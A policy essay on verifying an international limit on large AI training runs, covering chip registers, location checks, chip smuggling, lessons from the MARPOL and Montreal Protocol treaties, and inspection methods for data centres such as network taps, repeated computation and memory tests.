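Governments could produce a better count than Epoch AI, because they can order companies to hand over sales records that it never sees. But the initial count would still depend on what each state chose to declare, checked against invoices several years old. Unregistered chips would become a smaller percentage of the stock as new, registered ones were added, but until they failed, a million H100s with no known owner could still complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in three days.

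### Confirming where a chip is

Once a chip is registered, someone has to check that it is at its registered location. The low-technology method is to send inspectors into the data centre to count the chips and install cameras, so that none can be removed unseen. Scher and Thiergart think states could use this method immediately. Baker's rough calculations suggest that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nuclear inspections. Concentration makes inspection easier, since 100,000 chips in one building require far fewer visits than the same number spread across 200 buildings.

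The other method works remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key (a secret number stored inside the chip) and sends it back. The server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip look more distant, but cannot speed it up. Using several servers can narrow down the area. The method is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but far too imprecise to identify the building.

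Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's key as the weak point. Anyone who extracts it can put another device in the approved place to send replies in place of the chip's, while the chip itself is used somewhere else. Current chips probably need better protection against tampering before a verifier could rely on them against a determined government. If the owner keeps a chip off the network, it sends no reply, so the verifier knows that it is missing but not where it went.

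Nvidia already has a commercial tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers confirm the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. It said the tool then covered just over 100,000 data-centre chips, which is equal to about 2% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. Nvidia also says it will keep visiting customers' sites to check on delivered products.

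Because so few companies design AI chips, coverage could rise quickly once somebody required it. A change to Nvidia's standard products would reach most new AI compute outside China within a few years, without a treaty body having to negotiate with each data centre.

### Laws that would require location checks

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way of verifying where exported AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the main options as inspections, statements by companies and location signals from the chips. It also relays an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could meet the bill's requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's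 account. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

The Chip Security Act is fairly loosely worded. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, claims no legal expertise but quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Any one of the listed mechanisms would satisfy the bill, and the Commerce Department would choose which and have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. One option is "periodic" audits, and Rehman objects that audits on a predictable schedule give an owner time to move chips in or out before the auditors arrive. Treaty inspections on a predictable schedule would have the same problem.

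The bill is not yet law. Negotiators are considering adding it to the annual defence bill, whose final text should appear in December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. His support improves the prospects for chip legislation in general.

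The bill leaves a large gap in the reference case. The passage that Rehman quotes covers chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, but not chips that stay in the United States, where most of the newer AI compute is. The US government could therefore learn a good deal about chips in Malaysia under the law, while the Chinese government might learn nothing about chips in Texas.

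### Resale and smuggling

American export controls are the nearest thing to a test of chip tracking under pressure, because they bar Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China, where companies badly want them. For years Nvidia maintained that nobody was smuggling those chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that on 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee he now believed it was happening. He said that Nvidia followed the export rules but could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together on it.

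Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that US officials are investigating because it is suspected of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. McGuire, drawing on reporting by The New York Times, says Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres when it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. The sellers needed no export licence because on paper the buyer was Singaporean.

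Huang testified that Nvidia had learned at some point that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025, but Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

Nobody has published how many chips were diverted. Senators pressed Huang on how many Megaspeed had received, and McGuire calls his answers evasive. As a rough estimate, if a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, a billion dollars buys 25,000 chips. That is three times as many as a year-long run at the threshold would need. Megaspeed may have diverted few or most of its chips, but a single customer of that size can hold more chips than the whole permissible error.

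This case was easy in one respect, because there was one dominant seller and one set of sales records. But the records were of limited use because the gap in the accounting arose after the sale, among server makers and resellers. McGuire thinks investigators could still establish the numbers by going through the books of Nvidia and all its customers, data centre by data centre. That accounting would be done late, by a government that has authority over the seller and can threaten prosecution. An international inspector would be in a weaker position.

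The November rules should improve the records somewhat. Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, so the US government will have applications naming the buyers there. But a licence does not show where a chip goes after delivery, and smugglers can route chips through a country that is not on the list.

Smuggling would also give China a reason to leave chips out of its opening declaration, even if it meant to keep every other part of the agreement. An honest declaration would list chips that Chinese companies had obtained in breach of American law, with serial numbers that could lead investigators back to the sellers. Negotiators would probably have to offer some kind of amnesty to get a true count.

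### Failed and scrapped chips

Every chip eventually leaves the register, and usually only its owner knows when. Suppose, for illustration, that operators retire 5% of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents each year. They would report a million units a year as broken, obsolete or scrapped. If one in 125 of those reports were false, the 8,000 chips needed for a year-long run would leave the register without any discrepancy in the records.

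Inspectors can close this gap by counting a dead chip as present until they have seen it destroyed. The owner keeps the chip in a sealed store until an inspector checks its serial number and watches someone crush it. Having few record-holders helps a little, because a hyperscaler can collect its failed chips in a handful of depots and makers get some faulty chips back under warranty. But big owners also scrap chips in large batches when they replace a generation, and a false entry is easier to hide in a batch of 50,000 than in a batch of 50.

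### When the state being checked keeps the records

So far, accounting for chips has depended on companies with some independence from the state being inspected. In China's own supply chain, every company from Huawei down answers to that state. While Huawei used foreign memory, Samsung and SK Hynix held records that put an upper limit on its output. That check disappears as the stockpiles of foreign memory run out. Ansari warns more generally that the concentration of chip-making, which makes this kind of oversight practical, will not last.

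Huawei produces far fewer chips than Nvidia, but even a small undercount of them could exceed the permissible error. If its manufacturer, SMIC, under-reported the 880,000 H100-equivalents expected for 2026 by 1%, the missing chips would equal 8,800 H100s, enough to cross the threshold within a year. Inspectors could work in the factory and install cameras there, as they do in nuclear plants, but they would have no second company's records to compare with what they saw.

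China would have a similar problem, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all subject to American law. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, would be especially hard to check. It designs many of its own chips and runs them in its own data centres, so for most of those chips it would write every record from order to disposal. The outside evidence would come from TSMC and the memory makers, and China's best check would be TSMC's factory in Taiwan.

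## Placing the duty on a few suppliers: oil tankers and ozone

Chip records are most reliable at the factory, where the fewest companies keep them. In the reference case, whoever trains the model must give notice. An agreement could also give suppliers duties, such as requiring chip makers to sell only chips that confirm their location, or requiring cloud companies to report customers who rent enough chips to cross the threshold. Two older treaties offer some evidence on whether this would help. The treaty on pollution from ships tried to change both what tanker crews did at sea and what shipyards built. The ozone treaty worked mainly through a few chemical manufacturers.

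### Two rules for the same tankers

Until the 1950s, tankers that had delivered their oil filled some of their tanks with seawater as ballast and washed out others. Oil left on the tank walls mixed with the water, and the captain pumped the mixture into the sea before reaching the next port. Ronald Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that about 0.4% of the cargo stuck to the walls, or 400 tons a voyage for an average tanker. Together, tankers discharged at least a million tons a year.

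The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) took effect in 1983 and addresses the problem in two ways. First, it limits discharges. Within 50 miles of a coast, the water a tanker releases must leave no visible trace of oil. Further out, the tanker may release at most 60 litres of oil per mile, and at most 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over the whole voyage. For the average tanker, with 400 tons of oil clinging to its tanks, the voyage limit is less than 7 tons.

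MARPOL also requires large tankers to have one or both of two kinds of equipment. Segregated ballast tanks carry only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing systems clean the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast tanks, and later ones need both.

| | Discharge limits | Equipment rules |
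|---|---|---|
| Who complies, and when | The crew, on every voyage | The owner, mostly when ordering the ship |
| How others find a breach | Aircraft and naval patrols, or inspectors who find suspiciously clean tanks at a loading port | Inspection at the shipyard or in any port |
| Who can act | The state that detects the breach or the state where the ship is registered, depending on the limit | Any state that detects the breach, which can also detain the ship |
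| Cost of complying | Careful work saves about $17,000 of oil a voyage | Segregated ballast costs $5 million a ship and $1,500 a voyage |
| Reception | Oil and shipping companies mostly in favour | Most shipping states against |

*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits, even though the discharge limits were cheaper and more popular. Oil companies had helped to propose the discharge limits, while shipping states accepted the equipment rules largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. By 1991 more than nine in ten large tankers had the equipment required for their age. Compliance with the discharge limits is harder to quantify because most discharges happen where nobody is watching.

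The comparison is good because both rules applied to the same countries in the same years and both gave shipowners a financial reason to cheat. The $17,000 of saved oil often belonged to an oil company that had hired the ship, while the crew had the extra work. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having few suppliers, because the equipment rules also made breaches easier to see and punish, and Mitchell's explanation depends on the combination.

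### Shipyards, certifiers and insurers

A captain can break a discharge limit without help from anyone ashore, and the evidence disperses. But an owner who wants a tanker without segregated ballast tanks needs a shipyard to build it, a classification society (a private body that surveys and certifies ships) to approve it and an insurer to cover it. None of those firms gets the $5 million that the owner saves, and each risks its reputation with other customers. The ship will also still lack the tanks ten years later, so an inspector in any port can discover the breach then.

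Much of this system existed before MARPOL, which kept the cost to governments down. In Hong Kong, whose procedure is typical, every oil tanker of 150 gross tonnage or more must carry a certificate that its structure and fittings meet the MARPOL requirements, according to a Legislative Council paper (2016). The Marine Department or a classification society surveys the ship before issuing the certificate.

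MARPOL placed the equipment duty on tanker owners, not their suppliers, but it worked through the suppliers because an owner could not easily break the rule without them. *Heterogeneities at Two Levels* (Mitchell 1994) describes the result as a system that prevented most violations and deterred the rest.

Penalties for illegal discharges were a weak deterrent. A port can detain a tanker that lacks the required equipment, and the owner loses money every day until it sails. Many discharge cases, though, go to the flag state, where the ship is registered, and owners often choose a flag state with low fees and weak enforcement. Szepes, in *MARPOL 73/78*, cites a Dutch study of the North Sea in which flag states properly investigated 17% of the violations reported to them, and 6% of the reports led to convictions and fines. In another Dutch study, port states referred 1,077 violations to flag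 states over seven years. About 5% of those cases had any kind of hearing, and about one case (just under 0.1%) ended in disciplinary action.

Szepes credits MARPOL with cutting oil pollution by ships from an estimated 2 million tons a year in the late 1980s to 450,000 by 2007. The estimates cover every kind of vessel and reflect both kinds of rule, so they don't isolate the effect of the equipment.

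Certificates and insurance have limits too. Maritime Reporter (1992) reports that BP considered 40% of the largest crude carriers then in service unacceptable for charter, which suggests that a ship could satisfy its certifiers and still be in poor condition. More recently, S&P Global counted 940 tankers that had broken Western sanctions or were at high risk of doing so. Blacklisted ships lose access to insurance and maintenance in many parts of the world, but they keep sailing. Certifiers and insurers have much less power over owners who have found other suppliers or can do without their services.

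### How DuPont came to support limits

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulation foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, agreeing to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later brought the deadline for a complete phase-out in developed countries forward to 1996.

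Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, count fewer than half a dozen major CFC producers. DuPont, an American company, had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. DuPont still made about half of American CFCs in the mid-1980s, according to MIT Technology Review's *Remembering the Montreal Protocol* (2007). The users ranged from electronics companies to garages that refilled car air conditioners.

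The Protocol limits production and also consumption, which it defines by a formula:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A government can calculate this from the records of chemical plants and customs offices without visiting any users. Each year it reports the national figures to the treaty's secretariat. The industry already had some practice at reporting, because DuPont had helped build a reliable reporting system for CFC production through its trade association.

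DuPont had resisted restrictions for a decade. It argued in the 1970s that the science was too uncertain to justify the economic damage, though it promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. European firms kept selling CFCs for that use, and American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the global market. The American manufacturers then had more plants than they needed, and they could not raise their prices in real terms for more than ten years.

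In 1985, British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. The following year, two DuPont scientists concluded from atmospheric models that the industry's growing production would cause significant ozone loss. DuPont also expected strict American regulation whatever happened abroad, and an international agreement would put its European competitors under similar rules.

Producers also stood to profit from limits on CFCs. The main CFCs earned little, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and only companies with advanced chemical engineering could make them. But customers would not pay that much while CFCs were freely available. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits, and in March 1988 it said it would stop making CFCs. DuPont's executives attributed the 1988 decision to new scientific findings alone. Maxwell and Briscoe think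 the science mattered but that the company already saw its future in substitutes in 1986.

### Separating small numbers from profit

The small number of producers and the existence of a profitable substitute helped the ozone treaty in different ways. With few producers, governments could count output at a small number of plants, and one company's decision could change what the whole industry expected. Once DuPont said it would stop making CFCs, its customers knew they had to redesign their products. DuPont wanted that outcome because it stood to profit from selling substitutes. A handful of producers with nothing else to sell could have used the same influence to block the treaty.

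Methyl bromide, a fumigant for strawberry and tomato fields, is close to a test of this. A few companies in the United States and Israel made most of the world's supply, and the Montreal Protocol covered it too. But growers and producers saw no alternative that would be as profitable. Developed countries were due to phase it out by 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions for its growers for years after that. Concentration alone did not make the industry willing to give up its product, though it may have helped with monitoring, since growers had to apply openly for permission to keep using the chemical.

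It is debatable how far the substitutes existed before the treaty. DuPont had identified several candidates by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, stresses that the company stopped its research at the start of the 1980s and resumed it only in 1986, when negotiations were under way. By its own account, it then spent $500 million within a few years. So the treaty helped create the profitable substitutes that made it popular with industry, which was possible because chemists already had some idea of which molecules might work.

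### Smuggled CFCs

A black market in CFCs emerged in the 1990s, which the negotiators had not foreseen. In some American ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics in smuggled value. DeSombre cites an industry estimate that smugglers may have supplied up to 20% of the CFCs then in use.

Smuggling was profitable because the rules on CFCs differed between countries. The United States taxed CFCs heavily from 1990, and by the mid-1990s the tax had roughly tripled the price of many ozone-depleting chemicals. Developing countries could keep producing them, and Russia had extra time to stop. Converting a car's air conditioner to a substitute cost between $200 and $800, so a garage with cheap smuggled gas could undercut its competitors and still make up to $2,000 on a canister. Smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled CFCs, which were legal, or declared that a cargo was only passing through an American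 port and then unloaded it there.

Large industrial users mostly avoided smuggled gas because they feared trouble with the tax authorities and because it often contained impurities that could damage expensive cooling systems. DeSombre expected the trade to shrink as old air conditioners wore out, and judged that it did not threaten the treaty in the long term.

An AI agreement could tolerate far less leakage. A leak of one chip in every 2,500 could supply an undeclared run that finishes within a year, and a leak of 20% is 500 times that. The CFC trade supplied thousands of small garages, while a hidden training run needs one organised buyer with thousands of chips. Impurities would not deter that buyer, because a smuggled H100 works as well as any other.

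### The return of CFC-11

Developing countries were also due to stop making CFC-11, which foam manufacturers used to make insulation, by 2010. In 2018 scientists at NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, and their colleagues reported that the amount in the air was falling more slowly than expected. CFC-11 breaks down at a known rate, so they could calculate emissions from its concentration, and they found that emissions had been rising since about 2012.

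The gas was more plentiful in the northern hemisphere than expected, which pointed to a source there. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan then measured high concentrations when the wind came from eastern China. Scientists combined these measurements with models of how the air had moved, and traced much of the increase to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

The treaty's members appointed a group of experts to investigate. The experts concluded that the most likely source was unreported production for insulation foam, according to *With CFC-11 Success Comes a Time to Reflect (Pt.II)*, which one of them wrote for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and The New York Times had also found the chemical in foam sold in China. Emissions began to fall soon after the discovery became public.

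National production reports had missed the problem. Collection methods differ between countries, and governments do not always know what happens in their own factories. NRDC concludes that without atmospheric monitoring the breach would probably have gone undetected. But the monitoring regularly covered only North America, Western Europe and East Asia, and scientists could never fully determine how much of the extra emissions came from each country.

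The industry's original concentration offered little protection in this case. The treaty had led the large, established producers to leave the market, but CFC-11 is simple enough for a small plant to make, and many small foam factories were buying it. The remaining risk came from producers that were not on the treaty's list.

### Chip makers in the shipyard's role

Advanced AI chips suit a rule on suppliers better than CFCs did. Nobody can make a modern AI chip in a small workshop, because a competitive plant costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on specialised machines from a few firms. Inspectors can also count and examine chips after they are sold. A rule could therefore require every new AI chip to contain a tamper-resistant key and respond to location checks, and factory inspectors could test samples before shipment.

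Like existing tankers, chips already in use would need a weaker rule, because owners cannot easily add location-reporting equipment to them. This might create a black market in old chips, because someone planning an undeclared training run would pay extra for a chip that cannot report its location, just as garages wanted CFCs for old air conditioners.

The requirement would also do less to prevent breaches than segregated ballast does. A tanker with separate ballast tanks has no oily ballast to discharge, but a chip that reports its location can still take part in an undeclared training run. A closer equivalent would be a chip that would not work in large groups unless an outside authority renewed its licence. That would prevent some breaches, but whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's data centres, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept the other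 having that power.

Tankers also have to visit foreign ports, where officials who don't answer to the flag state can inspect and detain them. A data centre stays in one country. If its owner needs commercial loans, insurance or repairs from the chip maker, those suppliers could insist on certified chips. But a government that pays for its own site and employs its own engineers needs none of them. The equipment rule would therefore work better on commercial owners than on a state that had decided to cheat.

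### Cloud companies and the rental bill

Cloud companies are suppliers too, and they already measure what they sell. At its top speed of 10^15 operations a second, an H100 performs 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. A customer therefore needs at least

10^26 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18) ≈ 28 million H100-hours

to reach the threshold, or about 14 million if it uses the faster, lower-precision number format. A cloud company could find every customer above 14 million hours from its billing records, without looking at anyone's code or data. If the developer also had to give notice of the run, inspectors could compare two reports from companies with different interests.

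The rule would catch many innocent customers. Renting 1,600 H100s all year uses 14 million GPU-hours, and plenty of businesses could need that many just to answer their own users. Inspectors could use a customer's bill to rule out a run above the threshold, but not to prove that one took place, so they would still need to check those customers' workloads.

A customer could also split its rental between five providers and use fewer than 3 million hours at each. The providers would notice only if they pooled their records, which is much easier for five companies than for several hundred. Spreading one training run over several clouds would also slow communication between chips.

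This method helps inspectors little when the supplier and user are the same company, as at Google and SpaceXAI, because there is no rental bill to check. A duty on cloud companies would cover OpenAI and Anthropic much better than Google, so an agreement would still have to bind users directly.

### No signal in the air and no substitute to sell

CFC-11 from every factory ends up in the same atmosphere, so scientists can compare the total with what governments have reported. No similar worldwide measurement would expose false reports from chip makers or cloud companies. A data centre's heat and power use are local signs, and they do not show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Even the atmospheric check took about six years to bring the CFC-11 emissions to public notice, whereas a large training run can be over in a month.

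Chip makers also lack DuPont's commercial reason to support limits. DuPont could sell its customers a more expensive gas that did the same job. A developer that agrees to train smaller models needs fewer chips, and Nvidia has no other product that would earn more because of the restriction. This matters less if an agreement only requires notice, as in the reference case, because it would not limit how many chips they could sell. Chip makers would still have to pay for the added security features and might lose customers who dislike being monitored.

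Another reason DuPont preferred an international rule was that it expected to face a strict American one anyway. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, Nvidia will have to provide location checks that Huawei does not, and it may likewise want a treaty that binds both. Nvidia's disadvantage would be small for now, since Huawei sells nearly all its AI chips in China. It would grow if Huawei began to compete for customers in the countries where Nvidia's chips have to report their location.

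## Inspecting declared data centres

Suppliers' records and location signals show where chips are, but someone has to examine the data centre to learn what the chips are used for. In the reference case, inspectors from a rival state would visit a declared site to check the declared training run and rule out an undeclared one in the same building.

Suppose the site has 100,000 servers with eight H100s each. Its 800,000 chips would make it somewhat smaller than Colossus 2 in Tennessee and more than six times as large as the Ulanqab campus in Inner Mongolia.

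### Declaration, arrival and chip count

In Scher and Thiergart's low-technology scheme, each state first declares where its AI data centres are and which chips they hold. For the reference case, the declaration would also have to list training runs, with their dates and the servers they use, because inspectors can only check what the state has declared.

Negotiators would like to leave small sites off the list. On its own, a site with fewer than about 1,600 H100s could not reach 10^26 operations in a year, even at top speed in a lower-precision number format. But a developer could link several modest sites into one training run. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford, assumes as a precaution that such training will lose hardly any efficiency. If that is right, a state with 20 giant campuses may still have to declare hundreds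 of smaller sites, however few developers it has.

Inspectors then arrive, preferably at short notice. This makes it hard for a host to hide hardware, because removing 1,000 servers takes days and leaves empty racks. But an operator can still hide a computing job, such as a training run, by stopping it and deleting its files while the inspectors are at the gate.

To count chips, inspectors compare the serial numbers on the machines with those on the register. Checking a random sample of register entries can reveal missing chips but not extra ones, because extra chips are not on the register. To find those, inspectors also have to choose racks at random from the floor plan and read the serial numbers there. Cameras at the exits then keep the count valid until the next visit.

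### How many sites and how many servers

A small number of sites helps inspectors most when they choose which ones to visit. If a state has 20 sites and inspectors visit five at random each year, each site has a 25% chance of a visit. With 1,000 sites, the chance is 0.5%, and inspectors would need to make 250 visits a year to raise it to 25%. With only 20 sites, inspectors could even keep a permanent team at each.

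The arithmetic changes once the inspectors are inside. Suppose the host has altered r of the site's N servers so that they can do work the records don't show. Inspectors examine a random sample and accept a probability b of missing every altered server. They then need to examine about

N × (1 − b^(1/r))

servers. For N = 100,000 and b = 0.05, the results are:

| Altered servers | H100s in them | Servers to examine |
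|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | 800 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | 80 | about 25,900 |

A run at the threshold needs about 8,000 H100s for a year, so examining a sample of 300 servers would usually catch a host who had altered enough of them for such a run. This assumes that inspectors recognise every altered server they examine. If they recognise only half, the sample has to double. At half an hour per server, five teams would need about four working days to examine 300 servers and more than seven working weeks to examine 2,950.

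The number of servers inspectors need to examine depends mainly on the share that have been altered. If 1% are altered, finding one takes about 300 examinations, whether a site has 10,000 servers or 100,000. Merging ten sites into one would therefore save inspectors nine journeys, but they would still need to examine as many servers.

A host with several big sites would be less likely to be caught if it kept the altered servers together than if it spread them among the sites. Suppose it has 20 such sites, and inspectors visit five a year and examine 300 servers at each. If all 1,000 altered servers are at one site, the inspectors have a 24% chance of finding one that year. If ten sites have 100 each, the chance rises to about 50%, because the inspectors are much more likely to visit a site that has some.

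The timing of visits is a bigger weakness. If a site receives one five-day visit in a year and hosts a 30-day undeclared run, there is only about a one in ten chance that the visit overlaps with the run. Inspectors therefore need records of what the chips did between visits, and a way to check them.

### How much work may stay unexplained

Scher and Thiergart propose that operators log their jobs and then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The 800,000 chips in the example provide about 7 billion H100-hours a year. A training run of 10^26 operations needs at least 28 million H100-hours at the usual precision, or 0.4% of the total, so inspectors would have to account for 99.6% of the site's chip-hours to rule one out.

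Inspectors could leave about 3% of the work unexplained at a site with 100,000 H100s, and almost a third at a site with 10,000. Concentrating chips in a few huge sites therefore makes it harder to confirm that each site is compliant. A violator could combine the unexplained computing time of several small sites, but would have to train one model across all of them.

### Measuring network traffic

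The least intrusive check measures how much data passes between servers. During training, many copies of the model process different text and then exchange enormous amounts of data to update their weights, but during inference each copy can answer users without communicating with the others. A cap on traffic between groups of chips could therefore block large training runs while barely affecting inference.

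Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this on two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the servers, roughly 100,000 times the inference average of about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to their proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes a second.

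They also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging corrections. DiLoCo reduced the traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but that was not enough to evade the limit. For a trillion-weight model, one exchange of about 2 terabytes would take 23 days at 1 megabyte a second. Compression would shorten that, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider better distributed training the main threat to the method.

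Under the cap, loading the trillion-weight model onto the chips at the start of every job would also take 23 days, so operators would need an exception for loading. A violator would then try to disguise training traffic as a model being loaded. The prototype relies on monitoring software on the operator's own machines. Against a hostile state, the cap would have to be built into hardware that the operator cannot alter without being detected.

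### Repeating part of the work

A more informative check is to repeat a small part of the recorded work and compare the results. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) sets out a design for two rival states. First, a device called a network tap copies the traffic on a cable and turns it into hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data and cannot be used to reconstruct it. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

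Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to feed the data behind those hashes into a sealed computer room on the site. If the data do not match their hash, the operator fails the check. If they match, machines trusted by each side separately repeat the computation to test whether the declared model produces the recorded output.

Cankaya's figures agree with the server arithmetic. If 300 checks find no false records, inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the records are false, and 3,000 such checks lower that limit to 0.1%. A fleet of 200,000 chips might answer 17 billion requests a day, so 3,000 checks would cover about one request in six million. The number of checks depends on the error inspectors will accept and hardly at all on how much work the site does, so a large site is no harder to check in this way.

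Computers do not always repeat a calculation exactly. They round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and eventually the word a language model outputs. To make results repeatable, Cankaya proposes recording the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how the job was divided among chips and how many requests each chip processed together. A reader of the draft objected that every program in a data centre would have to behave identically forever. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training.

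This matters a great deal because the reference case is about training. Inspectors could in principle take a saved copy of the model, repeat the next few training steps on the logged data and compare the result with the next saved copy. But each step depends on all the earlier ones, and far more data moves within a training cluster than to and from users. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready.

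A tap on the links between racks misses all traffic within a rack, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. For inference, Cankaya would put taps around groups of a few hundred chips. At 400 chips per group, the example site would have 2,000 groups to monitor, and spreading the same chips over 50 buildings would not change that number.

Some chips can also produce a signed record of which program and model they have loaded, a feature called confidential computing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes it as available now but unsuited to most large-scale work with the biggest models. Confidential computing also requires trust in the chip's maker, so China would have to trust Nvidia and the United States would have to trust Huawei. It gives little protection against skilled physical attacks.

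### Power meters and memory tests

Repeating recorded work shows that the records are true, but not that they are complete, because a violator could run a second job and leave it out. Power meters offer a rough test for unrecorded jobs. Busy chips draw more electricity, so inspectors can compare the total used with what the recorded jobs should have used. *AViD Workshop 2026* calls such measurements noisy and coarse, so they also reveal fewer commercial secrets.

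Coarse measurements are not enough at a very large site. Lucid Computing, a start-up that builds verification tools, aims to estimate a chip's computing from its power use with an error of at most 10%. An estimate 10% too low across the example site for a year would miss 700 million H100-hours, enough for 25 runs at the threshold. At a site with 10,000 H100s, the same error would miss about 9 million H100-hours, too few for one run at the usual precision.

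A memory test checks whether a machine is storing a hidden model or data. The inspector sends the machine a short random number, and the machine uses it to compute enough data to fill its memory. The inspector then asks for the contents of random locations and allows too little time to recompute them or fetch them from elsewhere. Correct answers show that the memory holds the inspector's data, leaving almost no room for anything else.

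Amodo's *Memory Wipes* reports experiments with H200 chips, an ordinary processor and a one-terabyte disk. Amodo allows a millisecond for each answer. The processor could perform about 40,900 steps of the calculation in that time, too few to rebuild a missing entry, which takes at least 65,536. Amodo estimates from these measurements that the procedure would take 43 minutes for one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system. Including the tray's disks could take more than 24 hours, because large disks slow down sharply after the first few gigabytes.

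All connected machines have to be tested at the same time, or a violator could move the hidden data from one to another. The operator of a huge site would have to stop everything at once or disconnect one part at a time, and inspectors would have to confirm that each part was really disconnected. Switches and other network equipment also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

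### The Amodo and Lucid pilots

Two pilots under way in 2026 try to turn these parts into working systems. Amodo is combining network taps with repeated computation on a rack of H200s, using DiFR, a statistical method that checks a model's output despite small rounding differences. Its announcement gives no results for the whole system, so the memory figures are the best measurements it has published on any of these parts.

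Lucid Computing is testing a wider mixture of devices on two servers with a total of 16 H100s, at a government-funded research institute that runs its normal work on the cluster. According to *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the system will test claims about where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded. Besides the power estimate, the targets include detecting any unauthorised move of the chips or network traffic above an agreed level.

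The institute plans the attacks on the system, and Lucid does not see the plan in advance. Before testing began, the two agreed on rules for publishing the results, including failures. This is better than a company testing its own product, but Lucid describes a plan for 18 months of work and reports no results yet. Lucid also runs a test cabinet in Sunnyvale. Qualified researchers can use it for free if they commit to publishing their findings, but Lucid does not guarantee them any AI chips.

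Lucid says that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has solved the problem of scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips, and Lucid expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices and proving that workers installed each one correctly. It also cites Amodo's assessment that, across the field, the mathematics of repeated computation has advanced well, but the security of the computers that repeat the work, the installation of taps and physical audits are all behind schedule. Having few developers would not reduce the number of devices, though it might let one approved design serve many sites.

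### When a check fails

A mismatch does not prove cheating. The operator may have recorded the wrong software version, a stray particle may have flipped a bit in memory, or the job may have been different from the one declared. Inspectors would first repeat the check, then ask for more logs, question the staff and perhaps examine the servers involved. Cankaya wants both states to agree beforehand on steps for deciding whether the cause was technical error or bad faith, but leaves those steps for later work.

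False alarms could overwhelm this procedure. If inspectors made 3,000 checks a month at each of 20 sites and one check in 1,000 failed for innocent reasons, they would have 60 false alarms to resolve every month. The reader who doubted that training could be repeated exactly also argued that a violator could exploit this by cheating at a rate that looks like ordinary error, until inspectors learn to ignore the alarms. The objection is stronger when software has to judge what a job was for than when the check is whether a number matches.

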